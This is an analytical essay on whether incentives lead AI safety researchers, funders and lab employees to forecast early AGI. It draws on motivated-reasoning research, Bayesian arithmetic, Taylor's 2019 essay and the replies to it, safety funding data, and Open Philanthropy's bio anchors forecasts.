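# Motivated reasoning toward short AI timelines among safety researchers, funders and lab employees

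## What the charge of motivated reasoning says and how it could be tested

In debates about artificial intelligence, a person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over when some milestone will arrive. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters often give only their median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. A person has short timelines if they put much of the probability in the ten years or so after they make the forecast.

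Forecasters do not all mean the same thing by AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on her Substack (2025) that she prefers "human-level AI", partly because the vaguer phrase prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a narrower milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which they expect in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

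Many people with short timelines work on making AI safe, pay for that work, or hold jobs at the companies that build AI. For safety researchers, the date when advanced AI arrives determines which projects can finish in time to matter and how urgent their field looks to outsiders. For funders, it determines whether to spend now or later. Both groups also care about leverage, the good that an extra hour or dollar does in a given scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares three scenarios and argues that leverage is not obviously greatest if advanced AI comes early. Lab employees often own shares, whose price depends partly on what investors think is coming.

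Critics say that these stakes bias the forecasts. Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, made the case against safety groups in a 2019 essay. Hanna and Bender criticize the companies, arguing that definitions of AGI vary in ways that suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in September 2026, discusses what the two companies might gain from warning about their own products shortly before they sell shares to the public. It also quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Much of this criticism is about warnings of danger, and only indirectly about when AGI will arrive. The two are easy to confuse because a warning that AI may soon escape control assumes that AI will soon be capable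 enough to do so. But a person can expect AGI in three years and not be alarmed, so evidence about one belief applies only partly to the other.

### What motivated reasoning is

The standard account comes from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person calls up. A student who wants to believe she will do well academically will recall more of her past successes than of her failures, and may build a theory about why her personality suits university. She then draws her conclusion from this material, without noticing that a different wish would have led her to gather different material.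 Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

However, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers led extraverts and introverts to believe that either extraversion or introversion brought success. Both groups shifted their view of themselves towards the useful trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In another, students who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but remained opposed. By analogy, an incentive might pull a forecaster's median forward by several years if the evidence is consistent with a range that wide. It would be much less likely to produce a belief in imminent AGI without supporting evidence.

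AGI forecasting leaves room for motivated reasoning because "AGI" is a very ambiguous term. Kunda describes work by David Dunning and colleagues, who found that people rate themselves above average more readily on ambiguous traits than on clear ones, and that the effect shrinks when the experimenter supplies a specific definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has slipped. A forecaster who wants an early date can get one by lowering the standard for AGI without saying so, so forecasts that state a milestone deserve a little more trust.

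Four things besides motivated reasoning can produce the same short forecast. A person may lie, whereas a motivated reasoner believes the forecast she gives. A person may make an honest mistake, such as extending a trend that was about to flatten, without wanting a particular answer. In self-selection, people who already expect AGI soon choose the work that this belief makes attractive, so their employer has many staff with short timelines that it did nothing to cause. In deference, a person adopts a forecast because respected colleagues hold it, without checking the reasons for it. Kunda limited her own subject in a similar way, leaving out studies in which motives affected only which people or information a person chose to observe, unless those choices showed biased reasoning.

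Her review also suggests a partial remedy. People who expect to justify their judgments to others think harder and show less of several common biases, but in Philip Tetlock's experiments this worked only if they were told before they saw the evidence. So a forecaster who knows from the start that somebody will score the forecast has some protection against bias. This protection is incomplete because wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available, and there is no agreed best method for predicting when an unprecedented technology will arrive.

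### What a motive does to testimony

A person with a motive to believe something can still be right, as an umbrella seller who predicts rain can be. But the motive changes how much a listener should learn from hearing the belief stated, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

Suppose that AGI is either near or far, and that a listener gives "near" a 25% chance. An unbiased expert says "soon" with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior odds by this ratio:

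$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of about 57%. Suppose the expert now has an incentive to say "soon", so that the probabilities of saying it become 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far. The ratio drops to 1.8 and the posterior odds to 0.6, which is a probability of 37.5%. The listener should discount the biased expert heavily but still move towards "near", up from 25%. To justify moving towards "far", a critic would have to show that the expert says "soon" *more* often when AGI is far than when it is near, and no ordinary incentive has that effect. If the expert would say "soon" either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 25%.

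With the same numbers, if the expert with the incentive says "not soon", the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one fifth, and the listener's probability should fall to about 6%. If the unbiased expert says "not soon", the ratio is one quarter and the probability should fall to about 8%. A lab employee or safety fundraiser who announces a later date, against their own interest, therefore deserves slightly more attention than a neutral observer who does the same.

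The number of experts who agree can also mislead, because a hundred colleagues who share one source provide little more evidence than that source does. Two biased experts who reach their views independently have a combined ratio of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, enough to raise the listener's estimate to about 52%. If the second expert defers to the first, the estimate should stay at 37.5%.

This argument applies to claims that a listener takes on trust. When a forecaster publishes a model with its inputs, readers can check the inputs, and the forecaster's financial interest matters less. The 0.5 in the example is also invented, and critics and defenders disagree about the true figure, which is how often people with a stake in the answer would say "soon" if AGI were far off.

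### Why bias is hard to tell from disagreement

Suppose a new AI model completes a programming job that takes an engineer a whole day. One researcher thinks that trends in computing usually continue, and shortens her timeline. Another remembers earlier AI booms that fizzled, suspects that the test was unrealistically tidy, and barely changes his. Each could accuse the other of motivated reasoning, but both may be updating correctly from different starting beliefs, which would produce much the same disagreement as bias would.

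Psychologists have struggled for decades to distinguish motivated reasoning from ordinary inference. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as sensible inference from prior expectations. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experiments on political bias still can't separate the two. In one, researchers describe the same study to different people as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source. When people judge the welcome version more favorably, researchers infer a motive. But the switch changes more than the motive. A conclusion that offends someone's politics usually also contradicts what that person already believes about the facts,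 and people judge such evidence more harshly even when they have no political stake.

How a person rates evidence may also be a poor guide to how it affects their beliefs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), cite an experiment that Kunda published in 1987, in which women read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. The heavy coffee drinkers criticised the research more than other readers did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A forecaster who harshly criticises a paper sceptical of short timelines may likewise have accepted its point.

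Better experiments avoid this problem by fixing what an unbiased person should conclude. In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans judged 16 political statements, half of them flattering to each party. After each judgement they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. Someone who gave a statement a 25% chance and then saw TRUE should therefore move to 40%, whatever the statement was about, and the researchers could measure how far people's answers were from that figure. Across two studies, they found little sign that more analytical people were more politically biased. Analytical people came closer to the correct figure, which is some evidence against the popular idea that clever people are just better at rationalising.

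Thaler, in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), tests for motivated reasoning by asking people for the median of their beliefs about some quantity, then showing them a message that says the true answer is above or below it. Each person has just called the two equally likely, so neither message is evidence about its source's reliability, and a Bayesian would trust both equally. Participants tended to put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they preferred.

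Nobody can run these experiments on the date of AGI, because the researcher has to know the right answer to send the signals. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) offers a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rational person ends up with the same belief whichever order the information comes in. If people who learn which side they are meant to favour before reading the facts reach different beliefs from people who learn it afterwards, a motive is probably affecting how they read the facts. In the first study, participants learned which party's members backed a ballot proposition either before or after seeing reasons for and against it, and the order made no difference. In the second, the researchers assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. People arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than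 people arguing against to say they would vote for it when they learned their side after reading the facts, and nearly 12% more likely when they knew it from the start.

Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend their time arguing. If they are right, the same may be true in the AI debate of people who defend a position in public for a living, including safety advocates, company executives and professional sceptics.

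### An incentive story for every side

Most accusations of bias are weak because someone could make a similar one against anybody. AI companies gain from near dates, which excite investors, but also from distant ones, since a legislator who thinks AGI is forty years off will not regulate it this year. Safety researchers need donors to feel some urgency, but they also have strong personal reasons to hope for more time. An academic who became known for deflating AI hype has a lot to lose if the hype turns out to be true. Since a critic can so easily tell a plausible story in either direction, plausibility is very weak evidence of bias. The accusation has to predict a difference between people who have the incentive and people who do not.

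In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) tries to test the version of the charge that concerns AI's danger rather than timelines. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. He notes that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. He also points to people who left AI companies at a financial cost, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who put about $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause.

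This is a strong reply to the theory of a corporate plot, but a weaker one to the charge of motivated reasoning about dates. The survey answers that Alexander cites concern danger, and a respondent could think AI is dangerous but a century away. Amodei cannot have formed his 2013 views because of Anthropic shares, although he could have had other motives, such as wanting to belong to a circle of people who took the subject seriously. Kokotajlo's choice is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because motivated reasoners also believe what they say.

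### Signs to look for

Without a clean experiment, the evidence has to come from what forecasters have said and done over the years. Four patterns would suggest bias, though each also has innocent explanations: errors that run in one direction, revisions that run in one direction, beliefs that change after a person joins an organisation, and a gap between words and actions.

If incentives pull dates forward, interested forecasters should predict events too early more often than too late, and should do so more than disinterested forecasters. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that most groups had expected too little progress, especially superforecasters (people with a proven record, mostly on geopolitical questions) and the general public. Company leaders had expected slightly too much. Their error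 was in the direction their incentives would push them, but it was small, so people with a motive to expect fast progress can evidently still forecast fairly well.

Revisions are informative because a forecaster who has used all the evidence cannot predict which way new evidence will move the forecast. In Thaler's model, a Bayesian is as likely to move above the old median as below it. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster keeps leaving something out, although a short run may only reflect the news. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They gave faster progress in coding as a main reason and noted that they had promised to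 update in both directions.

Forecast dates also drift later for a mathematical reason, even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year, if it has not arrived already, will always put the median about six and a half years ahead. Each year without AGI therefore moves the median date one year later.

If people's timelines shortened after they joined a lab or safety group, that would help distinguish motivated reasoning from self-selection, because people who self-select already hold the belief when they arrive. But a new job also brings inside information and persuasive colleagues, which could change their beliefs too. People who leave keep the information but lose some of the incentive, so if a former employee's timeline lengthened soon after they sold their shares, that would suggest motivated reasoning. An unchanged timeline would count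 against it, though people who quit are seldom typical of those who stay.

The last sign, and the one most often raised in conversation, is a gap between what people say about timelines and how they act, as when a funder announces AGI within three years and then approves a ten-year research programme. Such a gap suggests that the person is insincere or has never taken the belief quite seriously. It is a poor test for motivated reasoning, because people who have talked themselves into a date will often act on it. Some of the gap is also prudence. A researcher who gives AGI even odds of arriving by 2031 should still pay into a pension, because half of the probability lies after that.

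## How near dates help safety groups raise money and attention

A charity that works on a danger thirty years away competes for donations with charities that can save lives this year. If the danger is five years away, the charity has a much stronger case to make to donors, graduates choosing jobs and journalists. A safety group can therefore grow faster by persuading people that AGI is near, whether or not it is. It then has more staff to repeat the forecast, which may bring in more donors.

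### Taylor's essay

Jessica Taylor made the best-known version of this argument in "The AI Timelines Scam", which she posted in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. She started from ordinary business. Optimistic entrepreneurs get more funding than pessimistic ones, and an AI project is worth more to a funder if AI is achievable soon, so people who need money are under pressure to overstate the chance. Her main example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain by 2019, and by Taylor's figure the EU provided 1.3 billion euros. No such simulation existed in 2019. (Taylor wrote that the project already had a reputation as a failure by 2013, which is too early, since it only started that year.)

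Her second example was the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which the Japanese government started in 1982 to try to create AI by running logic programs on many processors at once. The project cost about $400 million and fell far short of its goals, but while it lasted, fear of it helped American companies and the Defense Department justify large programmes of their own. Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk, where people said that DeepMind or China would build AGI soon and carelessly, so the careful people had to build it first. Anyone who convinces a funder of such a threat can use it to argue for funding.

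Both cases show that a bold prediction can attract money and then fail. They don't show how often this happens, because Taylor chose two failures. The scientists who promised in 1990 to sequence the human genome within 15 years also raised billions, and they finished early. Markram and the Japanese government also promised to build something, whereas a safety group asks for money to guard against what others build.

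Taylor's argument about secrecy applies more directly to safety groups. She described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. The worry about helping others is not absurd, and one commenter compared it to the caution of physicists who suspected that nuclear weapons were possible. But outsiders can't distinguish a group with good secret reasons from a group with none, so a claim to have secret reasons should not change anyone's mind. Another commenter suggested that, as a compromise, the group publish its whole probability distribution, say what share of its reasoning it is withholding, and explain the rest.

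Taylor also pointed to how AI researchers treat their critics. They shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not produce AGI. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, tweeted an article in which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio seemed to agree with him. Most replies were critical, and Taylor thought they attacked Marcus for speaking up while more or less conceding his point.

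This is Taylor's weakest evidence, because people who defend deep learning but say AGI is distant are not protecting short timelines. Zachary Lipton, a professor whose reply she had quoted, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was, and Taylor apologised for taking him out of context. Other readers noted that Yann LeCun, who often argued with Marcus, kept telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far off.

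Taylor claimed that social pressures distort estimates of when AGI will arrive, especially towards short timelines, and that the effect was large by 2019, when 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years. She did not claim that AGI was certainly more than 20 years away, or that most of the people involved were consciously lying. She also did not address the technical arguments for short timelines, partly because she thought Marcus had already said most of what she would say.

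### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who later wrote against the theory of a corporate plot, replied to her in the comments. He agreed that companies were probably too optimistic about dates. But he said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits and hadn't got their views from industry, so executives' bias was not much of an argument against short timelines.

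His main objection was that a critic could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines, so Taylor's should not change readers' views. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would at least give some idea of which pressure was stronger.

Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias without lying. She added that courts still hear cases even though a clever lawyer could argue either side. She accepted that people also felt pulled towards mainstream opinion, which at the time included medium and long timelines. A one-sided case can be worth hearing, but Taylor had concluded that the distortion ran *especially* towards short timelines. That conclusion requires comparing the pressures in both directions, and she had examined only those towards short timelines.

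They also disagreed about the word "scam". Alexander thought that Taylor was using the language of fraud for sincere but biased reasoning, and in his later essay "Against Lie Inflation" he reserved the word "lie" for statements that the speaker knows to be false. Taylor answered that she did not know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying to his investors, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. She has a point from a donor's perspective, since money wasted on an honest mistake is still wasted. But the distinction matters for fixing the problem, because an auditor who can catch a fraudster with false accounts will find nothing wrong with a sincere forecaster who made twenty defensible choices that all pushed the forecast in the same direction.

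AI then advanced much faster than Taylor had expected. One commenter, who worked on applied deep learning, had predicted in 2019 that public opinion would turn against AI and that research funding would crash. Six years later, the commenter admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact and thought the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Taylor agreed that she had underestimated AI progress, but she stood by a narrower prediction that no AI would rapidly improve itself to overwhelming power by 2037. She thought people around her in 2017 had meant that kind of AI when they said "AGI in 20 years". The incentive she described may well have been real, but a reader who heavily discounted short timelines because of it would have forecast AI progress less accurately than one who ignored her.

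### Bias that nobody notices

Zhang (2021) made a more general version of the argument in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and it has supplied much of AI safety's funding and staff. Zhang worked for one of its research groups.

The essay retells the story of a consultant whom a startup paid in the 1990s to study whether its medical device was worth the cost. He believed he was being objective, but when he reread his paper about a decade later, he saw that he had shaded his estimates slightly in the device's favour at almost every step. The reviewers had noticed nothing because each estimate was reasonable on its own. Together, ten choices that each favour the device by 7% nearly double the result.

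Zhang thought motivated reasoning was most likely where people have strong ideological reasons to want a particular answer, get little feedback, and rarely meet respected outsiders who disagree. AGI forecasters get little feedback, since someone who predicts 2040 may not learn until then whether she was right.

Zhang was also concerned that who gets heard depends on self-selection and on whose conclusions someone is willing to fund. Donors can change what the public hears from safety groups without changing anyone's mind. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, five that expect AGI in 10 years and five that expect it in 30, and none of them changes its forecast. If donors respond to urgency, so that the first five grow by 40% a year and the others by 10%, the first five will employ 77% of the staff after five years, up from half. A journalist who then calls safety researchers at random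 will hear "ten years" about three times in four.

Zhang also looked for errors that mostly favour the organisation that made them, and gave several examples. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours had credited itself with changing people's plans. When Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned some of those people in more detail, several said 80,000 Hours had played a much smaller role. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had assumed that only 5% of pledgers would lapse each year, which Zhang considered too optimistic in hindsight. Zhang did not sample cases systematically and claimed only that these were consistent with widespread bias. None of them concerns the date of AGI. To check timelines in a similar way, someone could go through safety groups' published forecasts and see whether correcting their errors usually moved the date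 later.

### Which date suits a fundraiser

Safety groups raising money need a date for AGI that is close enough to worry people and far enough away for the work to be useful. If a group announced AGI for next year, a donor would ask what a four-year research programme could achieve by then.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let $T$ be the number of years until AGI and $L$ the number of years that the work takes. Suppose that a donor's sense of urgency halves with every ten years of distance, and that the donor also cares about the share of the remaining time in which the finished work will be in use. The strength of the appeal is then

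$$S(T) = 2^{-T/10}\left(1 - \frac{L}{T}\right)$$

and it is zero if AGI arrives before the work is finished.

| Years until AGI | Research programme ($L = 4$) | Campaign ($L = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The research programme raises the most money if donors expect AGI in about ten years, and the campaign does if they expect it in a little over four. These numbers are invented, but the best date for fundraising will be neither very near nor very far off whenever donors feel less urgency about distant dates and projects take time. The fundraising theory therefore predicts that groups with slow projects will prefer later dates than groups with quick ones. Even that pattern would have an innocent explanation, because people who expect AGI in four years have good reason to choose quick projects.

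A near date can also embarrass the people who announce it. A group that tells its donors "three years" has to face them in the fourth year, whereas a founder who says "twenty-five years" may have retired before anyone can check. The reception of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, shows both the benefit and the risk. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) reported that seemingly everyone had read the scenario or at least seen a tweet about it, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. It also mocked how quickly people revised their timelines that year. Some readers of *AI 2027* worried that if its predictions failed, people would use the failure to dismiss other warnings about AI. The date was surely part of the scenario's appeal, but the scenario also told a vivid story, and plenty of near forecasts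 get no attention.

Groups can also raise money by stressing how bad the outcome might be. A donor who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century has a strong reason to give, whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2060. A cynical fundraiser might do better to exaggerate the danger and stay vague about the year, because then there is no predicted date that could pass without a disaster.

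Some campaigners say their case doesn't depend on the date. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies and protests for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong plan. The same essay says that a good timeline estimate can be worth making partly as "a tool for outreach", and gives *AI 2027* as an example. It therefore acknowledges that dates help win attention, but this doesn't show that anyone changes a forecast for that purpose.

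### Whether the money followed the dates

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* quotes an estimate that spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The estimate comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which aimed to count money when researchers spent it. Relevant work in mainstream computer science was much harder to count. For 2024, the *Overview* lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Those three funders alone gave about $81 million, nine times the 2017 total, or growth of roughly 37% a year. A reader's looser tally reached $189 million by adding guesses for AI companies, government grants and other donors.

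Funders planned to give more in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Macroscopic Ventures was planning to donate $100 million that year and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. The low end of the second range is only slightly more than the almost $20 million that the fund gave across all its causes in 2024.

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short timelines gained ground in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Scepticism returned later in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting that AI would soon start improving itself very rapidly. Nearly all of the ninefold growth in funding came before these swings, so they cannot have caused it. The plans for 2026 came afterwards. Earlier shifts in opinion, such as the one after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, may have brought in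 some of the money before 2024, but two years of figures are too few to tell.

Even a closer match between forecast dates and donations would prove little, because impressive new models both shorten people's timelines and make donors take AI safety more seriously. The two would move together even if no fundraiser mentioned a date. Funding also depends on luck in other markets. The reader's tally included $30 million a year for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, from a gift of cryptocurrency nominally worth $600 million. If donors do give more when AGI seems near, safety groups have an incentive to predict short timelines, but a critic would still have to show that this incentive affects their forecasts.

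The incentive may also differ from the one Taylor described, because one funder dominates. Open Philanthropy gave almost four fifths of the $81 million and had commissioned its own AI forecasts. A group that depended on it had more reason to say something its grantmakers would find credible than to say "soon". Zhang proposed independent evaluations of many leading effective altruism organisations but left out Open Philanthropy, because almost everyone who might criticise it relied on its money.

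Comparing individual groups would be a better test. If the theory is right, groups that announced near dates should have grown faster than similar groups that didn't, and groups that were running out of money should have been quicker to move their dates closer. This would require each charity's accounts over many years. *Historical EA funding data* reports that these were much harder to get than its compiler expected, and that the people he approached about collecting them showed little interest.

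## Open Philanthropy's commissioned forecasts and whether a funder shaped them

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in those figures, also paid its own staff to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. It published the results, so prospective grant applicants could read them. Some critics suspect that a funder committed to AI safety would skew such forecasts towards early dates, while others are convinced that Open Philanthropy skewed them towards late dates.

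Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started working on AI safety in 2015. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. People arguing about its forecasts mostly still use the old name.

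### Why the funder wanted forecasts

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced that the risks of advanced AI would become one of its major priorities. He defined *transformative AI* as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

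His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had reviewed surveys of AI researchers and trends in computing, but Karnofsky put little weight on either. He worried, among other things, that people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI and so lean towards early dates. He relied more on long technical discussions with three young researchers who were close friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He admitted they were not a representative sample. He also listed things that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI.

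Open Philanthropy had made its bet before it had a detailed model of when transformative AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known model, said in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), that the funder mainly wanted to know whether there was a good case for putting the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years in the tens of percent. She said it was already betting on that case while she worked. She called the question "both decision relevant and persuasion relevant". If the case held up, the funder would spend more on AI relative to other causes and find it easier to persuade other people. It could also make more specific bets, because it might already know which companies and methods would be important. If she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years, the funder would have moved towards slow projects, such as working with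 high-school students.

In his 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, Alexander put the funder's wealth at $20 billion and thought Cotra's report was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. The main forecasts from the funder and its staff were:

| Forecast | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's post | 2016 | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra's bio anchors | 2020 | Median about 2050 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 2021 | About 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 |
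| Cotra's personal update | 2022 | Median about 2040 |
| Davidson's compute-centric model | 2023 | Median about 2043 |

In his 2021 report, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from how long people had been trying to build it and how often comparable projects succeed, deliberately ignoring how AI research was going. His median was after 2100. In 2023, he extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up AI research before it becomes transformative.

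### How bio anchors arrives at a year

Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

Cotra started from the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that running an equivalent of it would take very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, about one for each time a connection between neurons fires. She assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's.

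Training a model takes far more computation than running it. To estimate how much more, Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors, most of them based on biology. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide published by the research group Epoch AI, gives the median number of operations for each and the weight she put on it:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
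| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

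Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. She considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the horizon, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change to it has helped. A model that learns to write one good sentence at a time gets feedback quickly, whereas one that has to learn from the success of whole research projects might wait months.

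These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years.
- After a surge up to 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

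Transformative AI becomes affordable when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. If $N$ is the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms, $S$ is the size of the largest training run in 2020, and $g$ is the yearly growth in effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it), the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log(N/S)}{\log g}$$

For the medium-horizon anchor, $N$ is 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the gap is a factor of 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Cotra's yearly growth factors for this anchor are 1.32 for price, 1.41 for spending and 1.41 for algorithms. Together they multiply to about 2.6 a year, which closes the gap in 27 years, in 2047. This simplified calculation leaves out the early surge in spending, which would make the date earlier, and the ceilings on each trend,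 which would make it later.

Cotra's full model, which combined all the anchors, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she posted the draft in September 2020, she warned in her cover note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were in flux and did not yet reflect the funder's "institutional view". Karnofsky later wrote that biological anchors are "about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines", and argued that the method was useful even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard.

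### The suspicion that the funder wanted early dates

A sceptic of short timelines could say that a funder decides to spend heavily on AI risk, then asks an employee whether AI is coming soon enough to justify the spending. In this account, the employee does the work honestly, but she chose to work there, her colleagues share the organisation's assumptions, and they review her draft before anyone outside sees it. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky disclosed that several of the reports he was recommending came from Open Philanthropy and that he was its co-chief executive.

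If Open Philanthropy's interests shaped the forecasts, the effect should appear in the probability of transformative AI by 2036, because the funder's strategy depended on that figure rather than on the median. The funder needed a probability of at least 10% by 2036, so it didn't need a median as early as 2030, and 2050 would have been adequate. Cotra's estimate for 2036 was about 15%, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). That is high enough to support the existing policy, so the late median is weaker evidence against the funder's influence than it might seem.

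Davidson's 2021 report is better evidence against the claim that Open Philanthropy shaped the forecasts it commissioned. His central estimate of 8% by 2036 fell slightly short of Karnofsky's threshold, and Open Philanthropy published the report anyway. An organisation that only wanted support for its strategy could have withheld it.

### Yudkowsky's charge that it wanted late ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, made the opposite accusation in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy had used bad reasoning to put AGI about 30 years away and the chance of AI ruin below 10%, and that these beliefs had controlled its grants. He also thought it had promoted them publicly at the expense of views he considered saner. He recalled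 staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented how the funder thought, and that MIRI should address such views if it wanted money.

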